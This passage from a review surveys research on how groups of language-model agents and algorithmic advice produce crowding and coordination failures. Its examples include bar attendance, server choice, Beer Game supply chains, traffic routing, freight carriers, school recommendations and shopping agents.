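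In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the threshold. Agents did respond to crowding, as those inside stayed where they were in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it wasn't. The agents started out identical, but their memories diverged, and in one run an agent repeatedly left to make room for others. Takata and colleagues credit shared hashtags with keeping agents in the bar, but the exit rate began to fall several steps before the first hashtag appeared, so something else must have started the decline. It's hard to call the result a coordination failure, because the agents received no payoffs and many of their messages were cheerful invitations to join in, so they may have preferred company to comfort.

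Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, gave agents explicit payoffs and varied how much each could see of the others' past choices. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played El Farol for 20 rounds. An agent earned 10 for going to the bar if at most six agents went, −2 for going if more did, and 1 for staying home. Every agent learned the previous round's attendance, and the researchers added as many as 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions.

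The group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 192 without links and 125 with all 90 links. The second figure is close to the 128 or so that the group would have earned if everyone had always stayed home. The best possible total was about 821, so the agents did badly even without links. A likely reason the links made things worse is that agents tended to avoid whatever the agents they observed had just done. When they all see the same crowd at the bar, they all stay home next time.

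The arrangement of links also mattered. With 40 links, the group did worst when it consisted of two tight clusters joined by a bridge. These results come from one congestion game and one model. The prompt also told agents that going was "usually the better choice", which may have made crowding more likely.

### Tests on current models

In October 2026, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari ran the experiments for *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Each agent had one job to finish and chose between two servers, one that could process six jobs per round and one that could process two.

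Sixteen copies of GPT-6 Luna behaved much like bar-goers who expect the same attendance as last week. When they could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten whose requests failed then all switched to the smaller one, and the eight that were still waiting all returned to the larger one. This happened in all 12 groups. When the counts were hidden, the agents whose requests failed mostly retried the larger server, and the group finished its jobs sooner.

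The main test began after the larger server failed. Nine agents had one round left. The status report still listed the server as down, but a newer record showed that it had just completed a job. Four of the five models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) sent all or nearly all of their requests to the larger server. They completed about six jobs when eight were possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many requests to the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs.

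The agents had correct information about the larger server, so the crowding did not come from a shared factual mistake. But if eight others choose that server, a ninth agent has a two-thirds chance of success there and is certain to succeed at the other one. If all nine had independently chosen the larger server with a probability of 0.74, they would have completed 7.40 jobs on average. Telling the agents that nine of them were active did not solve the problem. Haiku still always chose the larger server, while Luna's requests became more concentrated with one report layout and less concentrated with another.

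All four models crowded the same server to almost the same degree, even though Opus and Sol reasoned at medium effort while Haiku and Luna reasoned little or not at all. These results don't support the idea that smarter agents do worse.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others they all received different ones. The table shows the average number of completed jobs:

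| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

This is close to a direct test of the variance formula. Across all its groups, Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to the larger server when group members had the same number and 158 when they had different ones. The average choice barely changed, so the gain came from lower correlation within each group. Sol followed its own rule for using the number, never choosing the smaller server when the number was below 0.7 and usually choosing it when the number was higher. Haiku ignored the numbers, so a method that spreads out one model's choices may not spread out another's.

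Crowding did no damage when there was slack. Haiku still sent every request to the larger server when there were six jobs left instead of nine, or when there was a second round to finish them, but it lost nothing.

### Copies that know they are copies

An agent that knows the others are copies of itself can expect them all to reach the same conclusion. In the mutual fund, this would prevent a run, because the copies would see that they will either all stay or all redeem, and that staying pays more. At El Farol, the copies can conclude only that a definite decision to go or to stay home will fail.

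Copies that know they will all use the same probability of going can still do better by picking 0.5 instead of the equilibrium's 0.60, which raises their average payoff from zero to 0.48. At 0.5, an ordinary bar-goer would be tempted to go every week, but a copy knows that the others would do the same.

Choosing at random can only achieve so much. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculate the best possible chance that N agents pick N different targets out of K if they all choose independently with the same probabilities:

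(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Two identical vans that choose independently between two roads will take different roads at most half the time, and three identical agents will choose three different targets at most 22% of the time. Trying to predict the others doesn't remove this limit, because an agent that simulates its copy repeats its own reasoning. Two agents predicted each other's choice more than 90% of the time when they had to pick the same ball from a table, but only about 30% of the time when they had to pick different balls.

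In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. They scored the results so that 0 was the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 was the best joint outcome and −1 was the worst joint outcome. Copies often did well when they had to make the same choice. When they had to make different choices, several open models scored below −0.5, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored far higher. Larger open models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

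It isn't clear that knowing about the copies explains the two strong results, because Sinishaw and colleagues compared the models with an equilibrium, not with the same models facing an unknown partner. Two players with identical information also can't reliably choose differently, so something probably distinguished the players in the successful pairs. The experimenters queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and those labels may have been enough.

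Labels help agents coordinate only if the agents also share a rule for using them. Yuan and colleagues called one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower", but at temperature zero the pair kept choosing the same ball and never completed the task. The researchers then asked each agent to work out whether a target required joining or splitting up, and to act according to its role. The agents succeeded 99.6% of the time across three kinds of task, compared with 71.1% when they tried to predict each other from the same information.

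A rule can also sound convincing and still fail to coordinate the agents. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 4.5. Two players had to choose the same one of five levers, but each saw the levers numbered in a different order. The model correctly reasoned that one player should switch to the other's lever while the other stayed put. It proposed that both start with their own lever 1, and that a player switch if the other's lever had a higher number than its own. But if they started on different levers, each would see the other's lever as higher-numbered, so both would switch and still not match.

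This rule fails unless the players happen to start on the same lever. Each sees the other on a lever numbered above 1, so both switch and trade places. Each then sees the other on lever 1, so both stay for good. The rule compares numbers that look the same to both players, so it can't determine who should move. A private coin toss would do better, since sooner or later one player would switch while the other stayed.

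An incomplete rule can backfire even when agents have different numbers. In another server test, Ezaki and colleagues told agents whose private number was below 0.22 to use the smaller server and let the rest choose freely. Haiku's completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.33 because the rest all chose the larger server. Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the agents free to choose also chose the smaller server. When the rule assigned every agent a server, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. They still fell short of eight because each agent's number was drawn separately, so the number of agents sent to the smaller server varied from group to group.

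## Supply chains, routes and freight

In the server tests, each agent learned within a round whether its request had succeeded. But a firm that reorders stock may wait weeks for a delivery and has to place several more orders in the meantime, while its supplier waits for deliveries too. In such chains, swings in orders tend to grow from the retailer up to the factory, which managers call the bullwhip effect.

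### The Beer Game week by week

The classic experiment on this effect is the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week, every player receives a delivery, gets a new order from the player below, ships as much as it can and decides how many cases to order from above. Unfilled orders carry over as a backlog. The players all want to keep the chain's total cost low, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

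In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. In their version, each case in stock costs 0.50 a week and each case owed costs 1.00. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes two more. Customers buy 4 cases a week at first and 8 a week from week 5.

The table shows two imaginary retailers going through this change. Each holds 12 cases, wants to keep 12 and has a wholesaler that always delivers in full. The hasty retailer counts only the cases on its shelves when it orders, while the careful one also counts those already on their way.

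| Week | Customers buy | Careful: stock left | Careful: order | Hasty: stock left | Hasty: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 32 | 0 |

When sales rise to 8 cases a week, deliveries stay at 4 for three weeks, so each retailer will fall 12 cases short. The careful retailer orders those 12 once, on top of the 8 it has just sold. The hasty retailer orders for the same shortfall several times as its stock runs down, so it ends up with 32 cases and orders nothing for four weeks.

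Even the careful retailer's orders jump from 4 to 20 and then drop to 8, although sales rose only from 4 to 8. The wholesaler sees the orders but not the sales, so it can't tell a lasting rise from a one-off correction.

### How forecasting amplifies swings

Frank Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how much amplification to expect from firms that order sensibly. Suppose a retailer forecasts demand as the average of the last p periods and keeps enough stock, on hand and on order, to cover a lead time of L periods. Each period it orders what it has just sold, plus L times the change in its forecast. The forecast changes by 1/p of the difference between the newest sales figure and the one that drops out of the average. The order is therefore

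(1 + L/p) × newest sales − (L/p) × sales that drop out.

If sales in different periods are independent, the variance of orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of sales, which equals

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

This is a lower bound, because a retailer that also adjusts its safety stock to recent volatility adds more variation. With L = 2 and p = 5, the bound is 2.12. If three firms in a row order this way, each treating incoming orders as its demand, the variance grows at least 9.5-fold, so the last firm's orders swing at least three times as widely as sales.

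Sharing the sales figures helps only partly. If all three firms base their forecasts on what customers actually buy, their lead times add up to 6, and the formula gives 6.28 instead of 9.5. Averaging over 20 periods instead of 5 lowers the three-firm bound to about 1.8, but the firms then react slowly when demand really changes.

### Doubts about partners

All of this can happen even when the players trust each other, but distrust can also contribute to shortages. Suppose that customers buy exactly 4 cases every week and that all four players know it. The players would do best to order 4 cases each week, but this works only if each trusts the others to do it. If the distributor suspects that the wholesaler might panic, it orders a few extra cases as protection. The factory sees an increase that customer demand can't explain, and it has to guess what the distributor will do next. If the factory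 runs short, partly because of the extra orders, the distributor's caution looks justified, and it orders still more.

Croson, Donohue, Katok and Sterman (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, call this uncertainty about other players' decisions "coordination risk". In their experiments, orders swung even when players knew that demand was constant, and the swings still grew larger up the chain. The swings became smaller when the experimenters removed conditions that made partners hard to predict. Extra stock also reduced the swings. A player with a buffer has less reason to react to a strange order, even though partners are no more predictable.

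People also make the hasty retailer's mistake of ignoring orders already on the way, and in an earlier experiment Croson and Donohue attributed part of the bullwhip effect to it. This mistake and the distributor's suspicion are easy to confuse in a record of orders because both produce large orders after a shortage. They need different remedies, since counting outstanding orders correctly would fix the retailer's mistake without removing the distributor's suspicion.

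### When identical runs go differently

The best setup that Long and colleagues tested incurred an average cost of 652 over 20 weeks, 80% less than the 3,207 average for 11 teams of Georgia Tech students. A few very bad games raised the student average. The median team's cost was 1,735 and the best team's was 695.5, so the best AI setup beat the best students by only 6%. There is also some doubt about which model achieved this, because the main text names Qwen-3 4B but the detailed results list the older Qwen2.5 3B, which isn't a reasoning model. The discrepancy matters because Long and colleagues credit the gains mainly to better reasoning.

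They then ran a 25-week game 30 times per model, with the same demand and prompts each time:

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

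The retailer's orders differed little between runs, but the differences were larger further up the supply chain and in later weeks. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, in which orders vary between weeks of one game, it is variation in the same week's order between games that should have been identical.

To find the source, Long and colleagues split the variance of orders into two parts:

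variance of orders = variance of the average order across demand paths + average variance among runs with the same demand path.

Suppose a factory's agent orders 4 or 12 cases, equally often, when demand is low, and 16 or 24, equally often, when it is high. The average order is 8 when demand is low and 20 when it is high, so if the two levels are equally common, demand contributes a variance of 36. At each level, orders are 4 above or below their average, so the agent's own inconsistency contributes another 16, for a total of 52. Sharing sales data or smoothing forecasts mainly reduces the 36 that comes from demand.

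Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 cases every week, which made the demand part zero. Orders still spread out, most of all upstream and late in the game. Nobody told the wholesaler, distributor or factory that demand was constant, so this did not test coordination risk. But agents this erratic would give their partners good reason for the doubts that Croson and colleagues describe.

A simple model shows how small inconsistencies build up. Each agent aims for a stock level that covers θ weeks of forecast demand, and its forecast puts a weight of λ on the newest order. Random noise with variance σ² shifts the target each week. An agent that orders 5 cases too many this week will order 5 too few next week, once it counts the excess, so its noise enters the orders twice and adds 2σ². Each further stage then multiplies the variance by at least

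Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.1, Γ is about 1.69. The variance of the factory's orders is then at least 2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³), or about 21σ², even if customers never change what they buy.

### Voting, budget limits and training

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 samples per order, and the runs differed about as much as before. They conclude that the model's ordering policy is poor and that taking more samples only reproduces it.

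That explanation is incomplete, because a model that always made the same mistake would produce identical bad runs. The votes were probably close. If a model answers 8 with a probability of 52% and 16 with a probability of 48%, a vote among 100 samples still picks 16 about a third of the time. One such switch changes the stock and backlog the agents see the following week, so the runs diverge.

A spending limit works better because it blocks the largest orders regardless of the reasoning behind them. Long and colleagues capped total spending at twice total customer demand, which cut average costs with Qwen-3 4B by 22% and the highest cost by 45%. In the 20-week game, budget limits cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The experimenters knew how much customers would buy, which made the cap easier to set than it would be in business. A firm that underestimated demand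 would block orders it needed.

Long and colleagues achieved the lowest costs by training a model with reinforcement learning. They simulated batches of games with random demand, compared the costs, and adjusted the model to make the decisions that led to lower costs more likely. All four roles shared this model. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the agents performed worse than with no training.

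The results don't quite support Long and colleagues' conclusion that training needs cost data from the whole chain. Of the several ways they tried of scoring decisions, the one behind the successful result judged each decision by the later costs of the agent that made it, not by the chain's total. The successful and failed versions therefore differed mainly in whether the roles shared a model. Sharing may help because each role learns alongside partners that follow the same policy, whereas four separate models each have to keep adjusting to three others that are also changing. Independent firms would find a shared model about as hard to arrange as shared accounts, but for different reasons.

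### Adding a stronger agent

Real supply chains are unlikely to use one model throughout. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, tested mixed teams in a 20-week Beer Game, with weekly demand drawn at random between 0 and 8. Their weaker models were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and their stronger ones were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. In half of the experiments, every agent could see the stock and backlog of the whole chain. These are the average total costs when all four agents used the same model:

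| Model in all four roles | Each agent sees only its own stock | Agents see everyone's stock |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 |

Upgrading every agent in the chain lowered costs. But when agents saw only their own stock, upgrading just the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered that agent's cost and raised the chain's total. A better reasoner in one of these positions still receives distorted orders, and its prompt told it to minimize cost using local information. It can save money by holding less stock, for example, and leave its customer with the shortages. Upgrading only the retailer, which sees real demand, brought modest improvements.

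Jiang and colleagues report that sharing information removed this conflict. But their prompts for the agents with shared information also included an instruction to make "globally optimal decisions", so part of the improvement may come from that instruction. A fair test would give both groups the same instruction.

Supply chains may not need full transparency. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) let only two neighbouring firms share information and report benefits comparable to sharing across the whole chain. They also replaced two neighbouring agents in a team of small Llama models with stronger ones that shared information with each other. The mixed team's orders became about as steady as those of a team using only the larger Qwen 2.5 model. This is consistent with the finding that a lone upgrade can backfire, because here two partners improved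 together and could also see each other's stock. The results suggest that firms could start by sharing information with their direct suppliers, which is far easier than sharing it across a whole chain.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on several stock-ordering tasks, including one in which a single firm places one order and has no partners. GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model largely avoided the usual human biases in that task, but they did poorly at preventing the bullwhip effect. A model can evidently handle uncertain demand well and still have trouble with delays and partners.

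### Traffic that swings between roads

Players in a supply chain have separate jobs, but drivers who use a routing app compete for the same roads. An accurate report that a road is clear can therefore attract enough drivers to congest it, much as a forecast of a quiet night can fill the bar in the El Farol problem. Delayed reports make the congestion worse because drivers keep heading for the road after it has filled.

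Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, modelled two identical roads. Cars arrive at a constant rate, and travel time rises steeply as a road fills. A driver is more likely to choose the road with the shorter reported time, and a number β measures how strongly drivers respond to the difference. The reports are out of date by a delay τ. For small imbalances, the model reduces to one equation for g, the difference between the numbers of cars on the two roads:

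dg/dt = −A·g(t) − B·g(t − τ).

A measures how quickly the roads clear an imbalance by themselves. B measures how strongly new arrivals react to an old one, and equals half of β times the arrival rate times the travel time that one more car adds. If B is no larger than A, the swings die out however old the reports are. If B is larger, they die out only when

τ < arccos(−A/B) / √(B² − A²).

Beyond that point the swings grow. Eventually one road becomes so full that cars leave it more slowly than they arrive. Nearly everyone then takes the other road, and that one jams too.

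The table applies the condition to the roads in the model. Delays are in multiples of the time it takes to drive an empty road. The last column gives the share of drivers that can receive reports without risk of growing swings, however long the delay, assuming the rest split evenly between the roads.

| Traffic as share of capacity | Strength of response (β) | Longest stable delay if all drivers are informed | Share that can be informed at any delay |
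|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1 | 5.5 | 61% |
| 97% | 1 | 2.4 | 18% |
| 85% | 5 | 0.7 | 12% |

Krall and colleagues found that informing fewer drivers can help, and the last column shows why. Drivers without reports don't react to outdated information, so B falls in proportion to the share of drivers who get reports. The last row is the most relevant to automated vehicles. People ignore small differences in travel time or prefer a familiar road, whereas a program that always takes the fastest route has a very high β. Such programs could cause swings even when reports are fairly fresh.

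Krall and colleagues also tried reporting average traffic over a longer period. Averaging helped when reports were old, because a brief jam no longer sent everyone to the other road. But it did harm when reports were nearly current, because including older data added a delay.

Traffic can swing between routes even when reports are current. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) assume that the share of drivers taking each of two highways shifts gradually towards the faster one. When the two queues become equal, most drivers are still choosing the highway that used to be faster, so its queue grows longer than the other. Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose controlling how quickly drivers react, for instance through how often apps update their suggestions.

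In the two-highway example, the swings stay the same size as long as both highways are full. But the same equations imply that the total queue shrinks whenever cars arrive more slowly than the highways can let them through. So the swings should end when the rush does, unless arrivals exactly match capacity.

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models drivers who respond immediately to current travel times. Traffic in the model always settles down, but it may settle into a bad state. If many drivers follow the app closely, more of them may head for the faster route than it can admit, and a queue builds up at the entrance even though the two routes together have room for everyone. The model's travel times don't include the wait to enter a route, so drivers don't switch routes to avoid the queue.

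This work is mainly theory and simulation. Krall and colleagues checked their results on a simulated grid of streets, and Toso and colleagues used a detailed traffic simulator. Bianchin and Pasqualetti also draw on highway-sensor data, but to illustrate their model. The mathematical case that delayed reports can cause swings is strong, but measuring how often apps cause them on real roads would require comparing similar roads with different app use or update times.

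### Freight shippers that choose the same carrier

Carriers have limited capacity, as roads do, but they can also raise their prices and turn customers away. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market with 50 shippers and 20 carriers over 30 days. Each shipper was a language model with one load to send per day. It saw each carrier's price, customer rating, size and specialty, and named three carriers in order of preference. The platform offered the load to each in turn until one had room. If all three were full, the load was not shipped.

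On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. The favourite varied because the carriers differed between runs, but shippers built on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all had the same favourite for any given set of carriers. The shippers had no history to copy and couldn't see one another's choices.

Counting only first choices somewhat overstates the problem. A refusal does not harm a shipper if its second choice has room, so even a shipper that expects the best carrier to be crowded may reasonably try it first. Shippers are harmed when their second and third choices overlap as well. About one load in ten went unserved, although the carriers' combined capacity was 30% above expected demand.

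The market then partly corrected the crowding. Each day, a carrier changed its price by 10% of the gap between demand and capacity, so one with requests for three times its capacity charged 20% more the next day. In one run, the favourite reached the price ceiling within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. The three most popular carriers' combined share fell from 79% on the first day to 42% on average, still well above the 18% that random choice would produce. Shippers paid more as a result, with the average price rising from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, the favourite's share fell more slowly but about as far, so most of the spreading seems to have come from full carriers refusing requests.

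The length of the list mattered too. With GPT shippers, the top three carriers' share stayed around 26–31% when each shipper saw up to ten randomly chosen carriers, and rose to 43% when each saw all 20. Much of this is mechanical, because shippers can't all choose a carrier that appears on only some of their lists. But with Claude shippers, the share stayed between 25% and 31% across the same list lengths, so the choice of model also mattered.

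Ezaki and colleagues tested several changes to what the platform displays. Only showing shippers how much room each carrier had left that day had a clear effect. It cut the top three carriers' share from 46% to 29% and raised the average benefit to shippers from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit. Carriers also took loads that would otherwise have stayed behind. The combined benefit to shippers and carriers rose by less, from 0.63 to 0.76, which suggests that about two fifths of the shippers' gain came from carriers through lower prices. Displaying carriers' true reliability instead of customer ratings made no detectable difference, but reliability in this market didn't affect whether a load arrived.

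The figures for remaining room worked partly because the platform updated them after every booking, so each shipper could avoid carriers that earlier bookings had filled. If all 50 shippers had decided at the same moment, they would have seen 20 empty carriers and learned nothing about one another's choices. Old figures could be worse than none, because shippers would rush to whichever carrier had room an hour ago. In the server tests, GPT-6 Luna likewise did worse with the previous round's request counts than without them.

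## Recommendations and AI shopping agents

When the freight platform showed shippers how much room each carrier had left, this changed where the next loads went and therefore how much room remained. A forecast is performative if using it changes the outcome it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) sets out the mathematics, which applies to any platform that recommends a restaurant, a school or a product and then learns from what its users did.

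### Retraining on a forecast's own effects

Suppose a platform uses a predictor f. Let D(f) stand for the data that arise while people respond to f, and ℓ(z, f) for the predictor's loss, or penalty for error, on an observation z. Platforms usually retrain, which means fitting a new predictor to the latest data:

next f = the f′ with the lowest average ℓ(z, f′) when z comes from D(f).

A predictor is stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data gives the same predictor back. An optimal predictor has the lowest loss when each candidate is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

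The two definitions can lead to different forecasts. Suppose a restaurant gets 30 + 0.5f visitors on average when the forecast is f, with a variance of 5f because bigger crowds are more erratic. Retraining leads to a forecast of 60, which is right on average and has an expected squared error of 300. A forecast of 50 brings 55 visitors on average, so it is 5 too low, but its expected squared error is only 25 + 250 = 275. The platform can therefore make its forecasts more accurate by lowering them to keep some unpredictable customers away, and neither definition accounts for how well the customers eat.

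Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable predictor if

ε < γ / β.

ε measures how far the data shift when the predictor changes by one unit, and β measures how sharply the slope of the loss responds to such changes. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which keeps the best fit from jumping. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable predictor by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. On the feedback line with steady noise, ε is the absolute value of the slope b, so the forecasts there settled when b was 0.5 or −0.5 but not when it was −1.5.

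A forecast can become more or less accurate depending on how people respond to it. Suppose a music app has two new songs and puts the one it predicts will be more popular at the top. If 700 of 1,000 listeners play whatever is on top, the forecast comes true, but so would the opposite forecast. Retraining on those plays then keeps the same song on top indefinitely, even if listeners would have liked the other one better. By contrast, a forecast that a restaurant will be quiet tonight becomes less accurate as it draws people in.

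### Two restaurants and 1,000 assistants

Suppose 1,000 people each ask an assistant to choose between two restaurants. The first is worth 10 − n/100 to each of its n visitors, and the second is worth 9 − n/100. Every assistant correctly knows that the first is better when both are equally full. If they all choose it, everyone gets 0, though any one of them could have had 8.99 at the empty restaurant. If 550 go to the first and 450 to the second, everyone gets 4.5 and nobody gains by moving. (A planner could do slightly better with 525 and 475, but the average would rise only to 4.51.)

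A platform could try to find the good split by forecasting how much better the first restaurant will be tonight. If the forecast gap is d and 500 + k·d people go to the first restaurant, the actual gap is 1 − (k/50)·d. The table shows how many people go there if the platform first forecasts a gap of 1, then each night forecasts the gap it saw the night before.

| Response to the forecast (k) | Night 1 | Night 2 | Night 3 | Night 4 | Night 5 |
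|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people per point | 525 | 513 | 519 | 516 | 517 |
| 100 people per point | 600 | 400 | 800 | 0 | 1,000 |

Retraining settles only if k is below 50. Assistants that always pick the place with the better forecast respond too strongly, like the programs that always take the fastest road, so the whole crowd moves back and forth.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests whether assistants can avoid this problem by thinking about what the others will do. In the experiment, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads. Travel takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road. The researchers told every agent to consider how others might react to the same information, and varied the daily message.

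| Daily message | Typical travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes |
| Name of the less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes |

The tip without the warning worked well because only about half of the agents followed it. With the warning, about 96% of them crowded onto one road. An agent could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, yet none of the ten groups stopped crowding in 100 rounds. This was a failure of expectations about others, since the agents could see that the other road had been faster but avoided it because they expected a rush that never came. In one run that Ezaki and colleagues coded, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding.

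Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also followed the tip less after the warning, but they didn't settle on one road. Neither did GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned on. Groups of people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 minutes for the agents.

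### School recommendations in New York

New York City eighth-graders rank some of the city's more than 900 high school programs, and an algorithm matches them to seats. The city also tells applicants their chance of getting into each program, where "High" means at least 99%. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, worked with the school system to recommend strong programs near students' homes that their middle schools rarely sent anyone to. They recommended a program only if the student's chance was High.

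That chance is a forecast based on past applications, and recommendations are meant to change applications. Chiang and colleagues therefore reran the 2024–25 match in a simulator, assuming that a given share of students would each put one recommended program at the top of their list. When every eligible student received every suitable recommendation and 20% responded, 7 of 56 programs accepted fewer than 80% of the applicants whose chance had been rated High. When 50% responded, 15 programs did.

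To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues capped the number of students who could receive a recommendation for each program. Their method starts with generous caps, simulates the match and lowers the cap wherever too many promising applicants are rejected. It repeats this because students who miss out on one program compete for others. A second step hands out the recommendations within the caps. It can maximise their total number, or it can spread them by giving more weight to a student's first recommendation than to later ones. These are the simulated results at a 20% response:

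| Method | Recommendations | Students reached | Acceptance rate at recommended programs | Students placed in one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps, maximum total | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Caps, spread out | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The last method placed more students while making 10,000 fewer recommendations. It helped students with few suitable programs the most. The match rate rose from 51.6% without caps to 76.2% among students with only one suitable program, and from 91.3% to 95.8% among those with five or more.

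In autumn 2025, Chiang and colleagues emailed capped recommendations for 15 programs to the families of 444 students and compared them with 822 students who got only the usual messages. In the first group, 16.4% ranked a recommended program, while 10.5% of the second group ranked one that the method would have recommended to them. In the first group, 5.6% were placed in such a program, compared with 3.3% in the second, a difference that could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.071). All 25 students in the first group who were in the running for a recommended program got a place in one.

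The trial shows that the emails changed what families applied for, but it provides little evidence about the caps. It had no group that received uncapped recommendations, and the roughly 73 emailed students who ranked a recommended program were unlikely to crowd 15 programs. In the comparison group, 27 of 28 students considered for a place also got in. The case for caps therefore rests on the simulations, which depend on next year's applicants behaving like last year's. When Chiang and colleagues recalculated the caps with 2025–26 applications, those for 4 of the 15 programs fell to zero.

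Field evidence from other settings suggests that the danger is real. Chiang and colleagues cite work by Altmann and colleagues on online job-search advice, where the gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received the advice, and Neilson's finding that information and recommendation tools caused congestion in Chile's school choice system. In all these cases, the advice could be sound for each person alone but fails when the forecast behind it leaves out the other people who will follow it.

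### Agents that accept the first offer

Shopping agents can also crowd onto one seller without misjudging other buyers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches, asks businesses about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer gains only if the order includes everything requested, and gains more if it costs less.

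The agents chose the first proposal to arrive 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Even in its best case, GPT-4.1 chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold. The order of search results mattered much less, at least for the stronger models.

Accepting the first offer hurts a customer only if a better one would have followed. Another experiment suggests that agents miss better options. When the agents received 100 search results instead of 3, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results talk to more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor proposal, but they did not test that explanation separately.

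Each agent would show this bias on its own. A customer's payoff in the simulation doesn't depend on what other customers do, so a perfect forecast of their behavior would change nothing. But the bias would give businesses a reason to compete on speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes such a race among high-frequency traders, in which every firm pays to be fast because a faster rival would otherwise take its profits, and competition then eliminates the gains. Accurate expectations don't stop that race either, because a firm that expects its rivals to stay slow gains most by speeding up.

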